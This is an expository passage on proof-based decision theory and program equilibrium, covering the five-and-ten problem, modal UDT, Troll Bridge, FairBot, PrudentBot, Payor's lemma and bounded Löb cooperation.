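### Five dollars or ten

The five-and-ten problem shows how badly this can go. A $5 bill and a $10 bill lie on a table, and the agent may take one of them. U() returns 5 if A() = 5, and 10 if A() = 10. The agent, which is close to one that Demski and Garrabrant discuss, looks for a proof that gives both payoffs at once:

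(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)

If there is such a proof with x greater than y, the agent takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10. To ignore how long the search takes, suppose the agent can consult a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any given program ever stops. A program that searches for a PA proof of a sentence stops if and only if one exists, so the oracle can also tell the agent whether PA proves the sentence.

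Now let S be the sentence "(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0)". Its second half looks plainly wrong, but PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose S has a proof.
2. Then there is a proof with x = 5 and y = 0, so by its code the agent takes $5.
3. By the code of U(), taking $5 pays 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. The agent takes $5, so "A() = 10" is false, and the second half of S is true because its premise is false.
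5. So S is true.

This shows that PA proves □S → S. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves S. The oracle reports the proof, and the agent takes $5.

PA's conclusion that the agent gets nothing if it takes $10 is true because the agent does not take $10, and the agent does not take $10 because of the proof. A valid proof that misleads because the agent does not take the action in question is called a spurious proof. As *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* points out, the agent's rule contains a hidden version of "if I can prove that I will take $5, take $5", and by Löb's theorem, any rule of that form commits the agent to the action it names.

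*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the agent in this example isn't really maximising anything, because its programmer has told it to look for one arbitrary kind of statement. Without an oracle or a time limit, it could only take $5 or run forever. The same piece also points out that "the agent proves S" can mean either that S is provable or that a particular search finds the proof. These are equivalent if the agent has an oracle but not if its search is limited, in which case the argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for short proofs.

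The complaint about arbitrariness is partly right. The agent first checks for proofs that favour $5, and if it first checked for proofs that favour $10, the same reasoning would make it take $10. But every search has some order, and the builder of a theorem prover would not normally expect search order to affect which theorems are true.

### Doing what one has proved one won't do

Slepnev's agent avoids the trap with an extra step at the start:

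1. If PA proves "A() ≠ a" for some action a, take a at once.
2. Otherwise, for every action a, find a payoff u such that PA proves "A() = a → U() = u". If there is none for some action, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff found.

Vladimir Nesov formulated the opening step in April 2011. If the agent finds a proof in arithmetic that it will not take some action, it takes that action, which would make the proved statement false. The step is nicknamed "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers head for each other to see who swerves.

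To see what this does in the five-and-ten problem, suppose the agent checks $10 before $5 and PA proves "A() = 10 → U() = 0". PA also proves "A() = 10 → U() = 10" from the code of U(). The payoff can't be both 0 and 10, so PA would prove "A() ≠ 10", and the agent would take $10. Because the agent's code determines what it does once that proof exists, PA would also prove "A() = 10", a contradiction. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove that taking $10 pays nothing.

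For actions further down the agent's list, the argument requires that PA not prove its own inconsistency. This assumption is slightly stronger than consistency, and it holds if PA is sound.

The earlier derivation now fails at its second line. If PA proved S, the agent would take $10 instead of $5, which would make S false, so PA cannot derive S from □S.

This also completes the proof for Newcomb's problem. If PA is sound, the agent finds exactly one payoff for each action, so it takes one box and gets the million. Slepnev notes that the argument carries over easily to the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy. The agent never has to carry out its threat, which only keeps PA from settling which action the agent takes. As a result, for each action, PA cannot refute the premise that the agent takes it. Someone who accepts that PA is sound can prove "A() = 1", but PA cannot, so proving what the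 agent chooses requires a stronger system than the one it uses.

The agent is also optimal in a simple sense, because if PA proves that one of its actions is the best, the agent takes it. An earlier model searched for proofs up to a fixed length, and Slepnev disliked that the limit was an arbitrary constant that nobody could derive from the world program. The oracle removes the constant, but nobody can build the resulting agent. The oracle model also has no good way to handle an action with no provable payoff, which often happens in games whose players are not in symmetrical positions. Commenters on the post called games between identical programs with identical payoffs trivial, but said of unequal payoffs that "we have no foothold at all".

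### Modal UDT

Slepnev later restated the agent in provability logic, a small language with variables for sentences, the usual "and", "or" and "not", and the symbol □. The restated agent became known as modal UDT, because logicians call operators like □ modal and *UDT* stands for updateless decision theory. *A primer on provability logic* explains that the logic proves a formula exactly when PA proves every arithmetical sentence of that form. The logic is also useful because a computer can always decide whether it proves a given formula, which no computer can do for PA itself.

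*From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) shows how to translate a program into this language. Suppose U() pays 10 for action a₁ and 5 for action a₂. The agent takes a₁ if PA proves that a₁ leads to 10, and otherwise takes a₂. Write a for "A() = a₁" and u for "U() = 10". The world's code then gives u ↔ a, and the agent's code gives a ↔ □(a → u). Substituting a for u gives

a ↔ □(a → a)

Any sentence implies itself, and PA can prove this, so the right-hand side is true and the agent takes a₁. The general method uses a fixed-point theorem. If the outcomes appear in the agent's formula only inside □, the equations for agent and world have exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence. An ordinary computer can find this solution and so work out what the agent would do, even though the agent itself needs an impossible oracle. Fallenstein and Soares wrote a program for this in 2015.

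Modal UDT ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst. Starting with the best, it searches for a proof that some action leads to that outcome, and takes the first action for which it finds one. If it finds no proof for any outcome, it takes a default action. This order of search makes the explicit threat unnecessary. When the agent acts on a proof that an action leads to an outcome, it makes the proof's "if I take this action" true, so it gets that outcome if the proof system is sound. There may still be spurious proofs that an action leads to a worse outcome than it really does, but if the agent can also prove the real outcome, it finds that proof first. In the five-and-ten problem, it starts with the outcome 10, proves "A() = 10 → U() = 10", and stops searching.

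In November 2014 Fallenstein proved an optimality theorem for this agent. It applies to problems where the outcome depends only on the action, not on the reasoning or code that produced it. More exactly, provability logic must prove that if two agents take the same action, they get the same outcome. For every such problem there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT gets the best outcome any agent can get when it searches for proofs in PA with φ as an extra axiom.

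To prove this, let φ be the sentence that lists the definite outcome f(i) of each action i. With φ as an axiom, the agent can prove that the best action leads to the best outcome. It cannot first find a proof that some action leads to a still better outcome. If it did, it would take that action and, because the axioms are true, get an outcome better than the best possible one, which is a contradiction.

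An agent with this φ has been given the answers in advance, which seems to weaken the theorem. A comment under *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* shows that a strong enough consistency axiom can replace the problem-specific ones. An example is "PA is consistent, and remains so when this fact is added as an axiom", continued for as many levels as the problem needs. Such axioms eventually settle every variable-free sentence of provability logic. The post itself proves a comparative version of the theorem, in which modal UDT does at least as well as any rival rule if modal UDT's axioms are true and let it prove what the rival does in the problem and what the rival gets.

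The theorem strictly requires that only the action matter, so it does not cover problems where the payoff also depends on what PA can prove about the agent. For example, suppose action 2 always brings a middling outcome, while action 1 brings the worst outcome if PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, and the best outcome otherwise. A program that always takes action 1 gets the best outcome. But modal UDT with plain PA proves that if it takes action 1, it gets the worst outcome, so it takes action 2.

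Adding consistency axioms also has limits when the environment contains predictors. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* considers an "escalating" agent that uses a proof system with more consistency axioms at each stage of its search. Even a system with a hundred levels of these axioms cannot always predict what this agent will do. When the environment contains predictions made by such a system, a program that always takes the same action can do better than the escalating agent.

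### Evil problems

The theorem provides a suitable proof system for each problem, but no single system works for all of them. This follows from an argument by a LessWrong user called drnickbone, which Fallenstein put into provability logic. Every decision rule T that can be written in this language has an "evil" problem, in which the outcome depends on the action T takes in that same problem. The fixed-point theorem guarantees that this action is well defined. An agent gets the best outcome if its action differs from T's, and the second-best if it is the same.

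The payoff depends only on the action, so the problem meets the theorem's condition. T necessarily gets the second-best outcome, while a trivial program that always takes some other action gets the best. Modal UDT with stronger axioms can solve the evil problem of its weaker version, but it has an evil problem of its own.

How much this counts against T depends on the standard of comparison. The trivial program does better than T, but T could not have done better by acting differently, because the problem would have computed that action too and again given T the second-best outcome. Another defence is that the evil problem amounts to a computation slightly too hard for T, so a rival with more computing time can unsurprisingly do better. If T learns what the rival chooses, it can choose the same and do equally well.

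### Troll Bridge

One can also try to weed out spurious sentences by proof length. A commenter under Slepnev's post suggested ignoring "P → Q" if "not P" or "Q" has a shorter proof than the conditional. Someone replied that one could tamper with the proof system to make chosen proofs longer. Scott Garrabrant later made an informal conjecture connecting proof length with logical counterfactuals, and Sam Eisenstat answered it in *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*. Demski retold the counterexample as a story in *Troll Bridge* (2019).

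An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as faulty logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10, and wading through the stream instead is worth 0. In the formal version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. PA is consistent, so the bridge is safe. The agent takes the action with the highest provable payoff, and does not cross if it finds no proofs. PA can then reason as follows:

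1. Suppose PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. By its code, it crosses only if PA proves that crossing pays 10 or that crossing pays 0. Either of these contradicts the payoff in line 1, so PA proves that the agent does not cross.
4. PA then also proves "if the agent crosses, it gets 10", because the premise is refutable. The agent acts on any such proof, and PA can verify this, so PA proves that the agent crosses.
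5. PA has now proved a contradiction. It is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

So PA proves that if "crossing yields −10" is provable, then crossing yields −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing yields −10. It also proves that wading yields 0, so the agent wades.

Readers have found the argument hard to follow. Demski left out line 4, and commenters worked it out. The argument does not assume that whatever is provable is true, though this was disputed in the discussion of *Pitfalls with Proofs* (2022), which retells the story. The first line is only a supposition, and Löb's theorem allows PA to discharge it.

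The optimality theorem applies to Troll Bridge because the consistency of PA is a fixed fact and the payoff otherwise depends only on the action. An agent that adds "PA is consistent" to its axioms can prove that crossing yields 10, so it crosses. But if the troll instead tests the consistency of the enlarged system, this agent doesn't cross, for the same reason as before.

### Is the agent's reasoning wrong?

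Demski objects to this agent's reasons for wading, not to the choice itself. The agent acts only on proofs, and it cannot prove that its own logic is consistent, so it cannot prove that the bridge is safe. But he thinks it should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, whereas it is certain of an explosion and reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. Demski compares this to the smoking lesion problem, with inconsistency as the lesion. The agent adds "I cross" to what it knows and sees what follows, as an EDT agent does with "I smoke".

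In a version with probabilities, the odd reasoning leads to a real loss. The agent gives probability 0 to anything PA refutes. It crosses if its probability of crossing is 0, and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected payoff. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the probability-0 rule. Suppose PA proves that crossing has a payoff of −10. The agent then expects −10 from crossing, so it could only cross because of that rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem again, PA does prove that crossing has a payoff of −10, and the agent becomes certain of disaster. Even if the explosion's payoff were only −0.000001, the agent would give up a gain of 10 to avoid it, however unlikely it thought a fault in its logic was.

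One commenter thought the proof-based agent's reasoning was sane. The commenter argued that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that PA is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, so the agent had better not cross. Demski replied with an example from chess. A player sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves, but reasons that only bad players put their queen in danger, that a bad player would bungle the rest, and that the sacrifice would therefore fail. The player has used the supposed badness of the move as evidence that it is bad. Demski later granted that the proof-based agent's reasoning might be closer to sane, but he still thought the probabilistic agent was completely wrong, because it could have crossed as a calculated risk.

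Another commenter held that an observer who knows the code and sees the agent step onto the bridge is right to infer an explosion, but that the agent is wrong to make the same inference while deciding, because it should consider only the effects of its action. Demski agreed. Others argued that the result depends on incidental details of the program, since the proof fails if the agent crosses by default when it finds no proofs. Demski answered that one can change the troll to punish crossing by default too. Some defenders of proof-based agents call the problem unfair, because they think it makes sense for this agent to treat the consistency of PA as something it controls. Demski regards that as the crux of the disagreement.

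In Troll Bridge, the agent refuses to cross whatever it believed at the start. Punishing an agent is not enough to produce this result. If a troll blew up the bridge whenever a learning agent crossed as an experiment, an agent that started with a low estimate of the value of crossing would never learn to cross, but one that started with a high estimate would cross every time.

The agents in Troll Bridge rely on the threat to do what they have proved they won't do, or on something equivalent. Dropping it would bring back the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which arise far more easily. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski looks for another way out. Eisenstat had presented Troll Bridge as an argument for causal decision theory in a broad sense, in which the agent estimates what an action would bring about separately from what is true if it takes that action. Such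 an agent can prove that crossing implies disaster and still expect crossing to go well, which blocks the derivation. But Demski argues that if an agent's two estimates differ, one can offer it a set of bets on which it is certain to lose, and Eisenstat came to agree.

Demski therefore wants the agent to compute the two estimates separately, but wants them to agree in every situation that actually arises. Suppose both give 10 for crossing. Inside the hypothetical argument, a proof that crossing yields −10 would lower one estimate but not necessarily the other, so the agent might still cross without any contradiction in PA. The derivation would then fail, PA would never prove that crossing yields −10, and the two estimates would stay equal. Demski had not yet constructed such an agent. It would need rules strict enough to make the two estimates converge through experience, but loose enough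 that a proof about crossing does not automatically change both.

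## Programs that cooperate because each can prove the other will

Slepnev's agent does well against copies of itself, but it has little basis for choosing when the players differ. In a related line of research, two players each submit a program to play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each program can read the other's source code before it moves. The question in such a program game is which pairs of programs form a program equilibrium, in which neither player gains by replacing its own program.

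DefectBot, which always defects, forms an equilibrium with itself because no program can get a payoff above 0 against it. When programs can read each other's code, other equilibria are possible, including some in which both cooperate.

### CliqueBot

CliqueBot cooperates if its opponent's source code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each proposed this program in the 1980s, and Moshe Tennenholtz pointed out in 2004 that it forms an equilibrium with itself. Two CliqueBots get 2 each. If one player switches to another program, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the new program gets at most 0.

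This cooperation breaks very easily. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy's code is enough to make the other defect. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* reports that Howard wrote his CliqueBot in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory. So the two original CliqueBots would have defected against each other.

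Giving the program a list of acceptable opponents would work only if the builders of any two cooperating programs had anticipated each other. Running the opponent's code to see what it does fails if the opponent does the same, because neither run would ever end.

### FairBot and the proof of Löb's theorem

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, let the program reason about its opponent. Their FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it. The search has no length limit, so FairBot, like Slepnev's agent, needs a halting oracle. (Researchers have since treated DupocBot, which searches only short proofs, and checked cooperation proofs in Lean, as Levine reports.)

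Suppose the two players submit FairBots written in different programming languages. Let A be the sentence "player 1's FairBot cooperates" and B the sentence "player 2's FairBot cooperates". From the code, PA proves

A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A

Slepnev was the first to show that both programs find proofs and cooperate. This isn't obvious at first, because it also seems possible that there are no proofs to find and both defect.

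Let E be "A and B", the sentence that both FairBots cooperate. If E has a proof, then A and B each have one. Player 1's program finds the proof of B and cooperates, and player 2's program finds the proof of A and cooperates, so E is true. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □E → E. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves E.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about provability, which hold for all sentences φ and ψ:

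- If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ, because PA can check a finished proof.
- PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ), because a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ together make a proof of ψ.
- PA proves □φ → □□φ, because PA can also prove that it is able to check proofs.

It also uses a sentence L that refers to itself. Gödel's method for constructing such sentences provides an L for which PA proves L ↔ (□L → E). In words, L says "if this sentence is provable, then both FairBots cooperate". PA then proves each of these lines:

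1. L → (□L → E), which is half of the equivalence that defines L.
2. □(L → (□L → E)), because line 1 has a proof.
3. □L → (□□L → □E), by distributing □ over the arrows in line 2.
4. □L → □□L, by the last of the three facts.
5. □L → □E, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □E → E, from the code of the two FairBots.
7. □L → E, from lines 5 and 6.
8. L, because line 7 is the other side of the equivalence that defines L.
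9. □L, because line 8 has a proof.
10. E, from lines 7 and 9.

Only line 6 depends on the programs. The general theorem is that the same argument works for any other sentence in place of E, as long as PA proves line 6 for that sentence.

The proof leads to cooperation rather than defection because FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. If a program instead defected exactly when it could prove that its opponent defects, the same argument would show that two copies of it defect against each other.

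FairBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot cooperates with a program X only if PA proves "X cooperates with FairBot". If PA is sound, that sentence is true, so X does cooperate. Two FairBots therefore form a program equilibrium, a result that *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also derives. The two FairBots get 2 each, and a player could get more only by defecting against a FairBot that cooperates, which is impossible.

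The two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different axioms. In an example from Barasz and colleagues, one searches for proofs in PA plus "PA is consistent" and the other in PA plus "PA is inconsistent". Both systems include PA, which is enough to prove the ten lines, so the programs cooperate. But the second program has a false axiom, so the argument from soundness does not show that it is safe against other opponents.

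### Modal agents

FairBot belongs to a larger class of programs that Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent X bases its move only on what PA can prove about its opponent Z. It may consider how Z plays against X itself and against a fixed list of simpler modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ:

X cooperates with Z ↔ φ(Z cooperates with X, Z cooperates with Y₁, …, Z cooperates with Yₙ)

Here φ is a formula of provability logic in which every input appears inside a □. An agent whose formula mentions only itself and its opponent has rank 0, an agent whose formula also mentions agents of rank 0 has rank 1, and so on. FairBot has rank 0 because its formula is just □(Z cooperates with FairBot).

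A modal agent cannot react to how its opponent's code is written. If PA proves that two programs make the same moves against everyone, every modal agent makes the same move against both. CliqueBot treats a copy of itself differently from a copy with an added comment, so it is not a modal agent.

When two modal agents meet, substituting one formula into the other gives an equation for each move. The fixed-point theorem guarantees that the equations have one solution. One can find it with a Kripke frame, which is a set of "worlds" and a rule for which worlds are visible from which. Here the worlds form a finite chain numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the worlds visible from any world are those with lower numbers. A sentence □φ is true in a world if φ is true in every world visible from it.

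No world is visible from world 0, so every sentence that starts with □ is true there, including □⊥, where ⊥ stands for a false sentence such as 0 = 1. World 0 therefore represents what would hold if PA were inconsistent. In world 1, □⊥ is false because ⊥ is false in world 0, but □□⊥ is still true. Each further world rules out one more kind of inconsistency. If PA is sound, none of these inconsistencies is real, so the actual result of the match is the one that all sufficiently high-numbered worlds share.

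Because every input stands inside a □, a program's move in one world depends only on the worlds below it, and one can fill in the moves from the bottom up. For FairBot against FairBot:

- World 0: □A and □B are true, so both programs cooperate.
- World 1: A and B are true in world 0, so □A and □B are true and both programs cooperate again.
- The same happens in every later world.

The programs cooperate in every world, including world 0, so PA proves that they cooperate without any assumption about its own consistency.

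When FairBot plays DefectBot, the sentence "DefectBot cooperates" is ⊥, so FairBot's rule becomes A ↔ □⊥. FairBot cooperates in world 0 and defects in every other world, so in reality it defects. But PA cannot prove that FairBot defects, because that claim fails in world 0. The proof requires PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom "PA is consistent".

This process always ends. A boxed sentence can change from true to false further up the chain but never back, and once two neighbouring worlds agree on all the boxed sentences, nothing changes in later worlds. If a match involves m such sentences, the moves stay the same from world m onward. LaVictoire and colleagues wrote a Haskell program that computes the results.

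A commenter on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) suggests reading the worlds as days of a negotiation. FairBot cooperates on day 0, when there is no history, and on any later day if its opponent cooperated before.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, so FairBot gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues reject the defence, which some would make, that this is decent behaviour, because many things in the world behave like a CooperateBot without being anyone to whom we owe a favour. In their deliberately silly example, someone with a cold would rather stay at home than infect other people. The cold virus could "defect" by mutating into something worse but almost certainly won't, and nobody thinks this is a reason to go out and spread it in return.

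Their PrudentBot cooperates with X if two conditions hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

The condition about cooperation makes PrudentBot unexploitable, by the same argument as for FairBot. The condition about DefectBot makes it defect against opponents that cooperate regardless. The table gives the move of the program named first in each match.

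| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |

PrudentBot needs the stronger system, PA+1, for its DefectBot condition because FairBot and PrudentBot both cooperate with DefectBot in world 0, which PA cannot exclude. PA therefore cannot prove that either of them defects against DefectBot. If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, it would defect against FairBot and against its own copy. PA+1 excludes world 0 and can prove that both programs defect against DefectBot. Using a still stronger system for this condition would let PrudentBot cooperate with more programs at no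 extra risk.

The third program is necessary because no modal agent of rank 0 can cooperate with FairBot while defecting against CooperateBot. Suppose PA proves that a rank-0 agent X cooperates with FairBot. The only input to X's formula is whether the opponent cooperates with X. This input is true for CooperateBot, and for FairBot it is "PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot", which PA also proves. PA therefore proves that the two inputs are equivalent, so X cooperates with CooperateBot as well.

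No program, including PrudentBot, is the best possible, because for any program X there is an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. Restricting the competition to modal agents does not remove the problem. TrollBot cooperates with exactly those opponents that PA proves to cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot, which defects against DefectBot. WaitFairBot behaves like DefectBot in all worlds up to some number K and can cooperate only after that. If K is large enough, any modal agent that defects against DefectBot has already settled on defection by that point.

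An agent can be safe against every modal agent and still be exploited by other programs. JustBot, for example, cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. It makes the same moves as FairBot against every modal agent, so none of them can exploit it. But a program that cooperates with FairBot's exact code and defects against everything else will exploit JustBot.

Barasz and colleagues claim only to have shown that cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is possible, not that intelligent agents in general will cooperate. The players in their theorems exchange source code with perfect reliability and may need impractically long computations.

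### Other games

The definition of a modal agent extends to games with more players and more actions, with a separate formula for each action. *Robust Cooperation* warned that in such games the natural counterparts of FairBot can create a bargaining problem, in which several agreements are possible and nothing in the logic selects one.

*Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* finds that modal agents have no equilibrium in some games. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they differ. In the ordinary game's equilibrium, both players choose at random with equal chances. In the modal version, each player may choose its program at random, but the program is deterministic.

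Whatever probabilities one player assigns to its programs, the other can win almost every time. There are infinitely many modal agents, but one can list them, so some finite set contains the first player's choice with a probability of, say, 99%. Each program in this set eventually settles on one move as one goes up the chain of worlds. The other player submits a program that in each world makes the move that beats its opponent's move in the world below. Once the opponent has settled, this program wins in every later world. Making it stop adjusting after some fixed world turns it into a modal agent, and a high enough world works for the whole finite set. Either player can do this to the other, so there is no equilibrium.

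If the programs themselves can randomise, every finite game with algebraic payoffs again has an equilibrium, because each program can play its part in an equilibrium of the ordinary game. It is an open question whether there is always an equilibrium that no other outcome improves on for everyone. The post gives a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players do best overall when chance decides which one exploits the other. Modal agents can reach this outcome in equilibrium, but only if their rank has no upper limit.

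Cooperation sometimes fails for reasons that have little to do with the logic. Suppose three pirates each propose a way to divide ten gold coins, and a division takes effect if two of them propose it. Whatever the pirates plan to do, two of them can always gain by agreeing to take the third's share, even if they submit modal agents.

Results like these contributed to a loss of interest in modal agents. In a closing comment on *Modal combat*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, a commenter concludes that there is probably no deeply useful notion of an optimal modal agent. The commenter's work had moved to logical inductors, and modal agents remained useful mainly for illustrating basic ideas.

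### Payor's lemma

In 2023 another proof of cooperation revived the subject. Andrew Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, replaced Löb's theorem with a lemma by James Payor:

If PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x.

The proof is short. PA proves each of these lines:

1. x → (□x → x), which is true for any x.
2. □x → □(□x → x), because line 1 has a proof and □ distributes over the arrow.
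3. □(□x → x) → x, which is the assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because line 4 has a proof.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

Unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, this cooperation proof needs neither the self-referential sentence L nor the fact that □φ implies □□φ. Critch counts about 6 lines of logic in it, compared with about 18 in a cooperation proof that first proves Löb's theorem.

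He applies the lemma to groups. Let E now mean that every member of a group cooperates. Each member cooperates if it can prove the sentence "if every member can prove E, then E is true". So if all the members can prove this sentence, E is true. This conditional is the premise of Payor's lemma with E in place of x, so E follows. The members may use different proof systems, as long as each system extends PA.

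A commenter noticed that this rule could let a member cooperate for a bad reason. If the member could prove that E is unprovable, then "if E is provable, E is true" would follow trivially. This can't happen if PA is consistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, so a proof that E is unprovable would also prove that PA is consistent, and Gödel's theorem says that a consistent PA can't prove its own consistency.

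For two players, Payor's idea gives a program that cooperates exactly when it can prove "if my cooperation is provable, my opponent cooperates":

A ↔ □(□A → B)

*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* shows why two such programs cooperate. Suppose player 1's program defects in some world. Then a second world is visible from it, in which □A is true and B is false. Player 2's program defects in this second world, so a further world is visible from there, in which □B is true and A is false. But □A is true in the second world, so A must be true in every world visible from it, which is a contradiction. The post interprets the two steps as player 1 imagining player 2, who imagines player 1. The author's corresponding proof for FairBot went four worlds deep and required adding the sentence L by hand.

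### Is there only one FairBot?

Payor's program looks more sophisticated than FairBot, but the two make the same move in every match. A comment under Critch's post contains the argument:

- Suppose A is true. Then PA proves "□A → B", by the program's definition.
- A is equivalent to a claim that something is provable, so if A is true, PA proves A and also proves □A.
- PA therefore proves B, which shows that A implies □B.
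- Conversely, if PA proves B, it also proves the weaker sentence "□A → B", so the program cooperates.

Together these steps give A ↔ □B, which is FairBot's definition. The Kripke frames post's author published the same conclusion in July 2026 and conceded in the title that the "Payorian FairBot" was the original FairBot.

Payor's version is still easier to reason about, because the steps above prove cooperation from Payor's condition without using Löb's theorem. Deriving Payor's condition from FairBot's does use the theorem. In the world-by-world calculation, the theorem corresponds to the assumption that the chain of worlds has a bottom.

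*Is there only one FairBot?* (2026) asks whether every rank-0 modal agent that is unexploitable and cooperates with itself must be FairBot. A commenter, working with Claude, found that the answer is yes if the agent's formula has no □ inside another □, but no if nesting is allowed. The counterexample is a program that cooperates when PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates. It cooperates with its copy by Löb's theorem, and applying soundness twice shows that it is unexploitable. But against DefectBot it cooperates in worlds 0 and 1, and PA+1 excludes only world 0. PrudentBot therefore cannot prove that the program defects against DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against the program.

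Payor's lemma is also of interest because it might still work when proof is replaced by probability. *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) points out that Löb's theorem equates proving x with proving "if x is provable, then x". This makes little sense for probabilities, because someone can be confident that their estimate of x is accurate while considering x very unlikely. Payor's lemma does not rely on this equivalence, so the author considers it a better starting point, but had not yet found a decision rule based on it.

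### Cooperating for the right reason

Payor's dislike of the Löbian proofs led him to the lemma. In the comments under Critch's post, he says he wants agents to reason correctly about how their actions affect their opponents, and to cooperate because they see that mutual cooperation is possible and choose it. A FairBot instead looks for a proof about its opponent's move, and never compares the outcomes of cooperating and defecting.

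Payor illustrates the reasoning he wants with two players, Alice and Bob, who have perfect models of each other. Alice sees that Bob's decision depends on what he expects her to do. She should then notice that his expectation depends on her own choice, and ask what he would do if she cooperated, instead of modelling Bob modelling her, and so on forever.

Whether Bob would cooperate if Alice did is difficult to express in logic. James Payor's *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023) first tries the plain conditional A → B, "if Alice cooperates, Bob cooperates". Like the conditionals behind spurious proofs, it is automatically true if Alice defects. The construction also works only if Bob can prove that Alice never cooperates for reasons he cannot verify. Payor therefore prefers □A → B, "if Alice's cooperation is provable, Bob cooperates".

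By the end of the post, he doubts that he has escaped Löb's theorem. One of his constructions puts the self-referential part of the reasoning in a separate sentence X, which is true exactly when PA proves "X → A". When he applies this construction to a sentence A for which PA proves □A → A, he gets a short proof of Löb's theorem. He later added that he still thought his constructions had a better foundation, but could not explain why.

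The equivalence with FairBot makes his objection harder to answer. Payor's program also cooperates with CooperateBot, because "if my cooperation is provable, my opponent cooperates" is true whenever the opponent always cooperates. That statement can be true even if the opponent's move doesn't depend on the program's. An agent that chose to cooperate because of the consequences would also check what happens if it defects.

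A 2026 post on Kripke frames proposes a program that cooperates if it can prove both "if my cooperation is provable, my opponent cooperates" and "if my defection is provable, my opponent defects". The program fails against FairBot, defecting because it never finds the second proof. If Peano arithmetic (PA) were inconsistent, both the program's cooperation and its defection would be provable, and FairBot would cooperate despite the proof of defection. PA cannot rule this out. The author then stopped trying to write modal agents directly and decided to look first for an algorithm that reports the consequences of each action, and then for a way to describe it in provability logic.

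## What changes when proofs must be short, and what computers have checked

No computer can run FairBot, because its search for proofs has no length limit and so requires a halting oracle. Against DefectBot there is no proof to find, but failing to find one so far doesn't show that none exists. Without the oracle, the search therefore never ends, and FairBot never reaches the instruction to defect.

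DupocBot(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", checks every string of at most k symbols for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The length limit makes the search finite, so DupocBot(k) always halts. If the proof system is sound, it is unexploitable at every k, for the same reason as FairBot.

When proofs must fit within a length limit, a program's choice can depend on how long a proof is, as well as on whether one exists. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) illustrates this with the mirror-image program CupodBot(k), "cooperate unless proof of defection". With a limit of k = 10 characters, CupodBot cooperates with DefectBot, because proving that DefectBot defects takes more than ten characters. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects.

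DupocBot(k) cooperates with its own copy if k is large enough. This result is harder to see, because each program needs a proof that the other's search succeeds, and a proof that followed this regress step by step would exceed any limit. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what the two programs would do. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% predicted that the searches would run out and both programs would defect.

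### Löb's theorem with a length limit

Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof exists but gives no information about its length, so it can't show that DupocBot finds one in time. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Andrew Critch proved a version that keeps track of lengths. Let S be a proof system and p(k) a statement about the number k. In the simplest case, the theorem is:

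If S proves "for every k, □ₖp(k) → p(k)", then there is a threshold K such that S proves "for every k > K, p(k)".

Critch's proof makes four assumptions about S:

- S can express every computable function.
- S can write the number k in roughly log k symbols, as binary notation does.
- S allows abbreviations inside a proof, so a long expression needs to appear only once.
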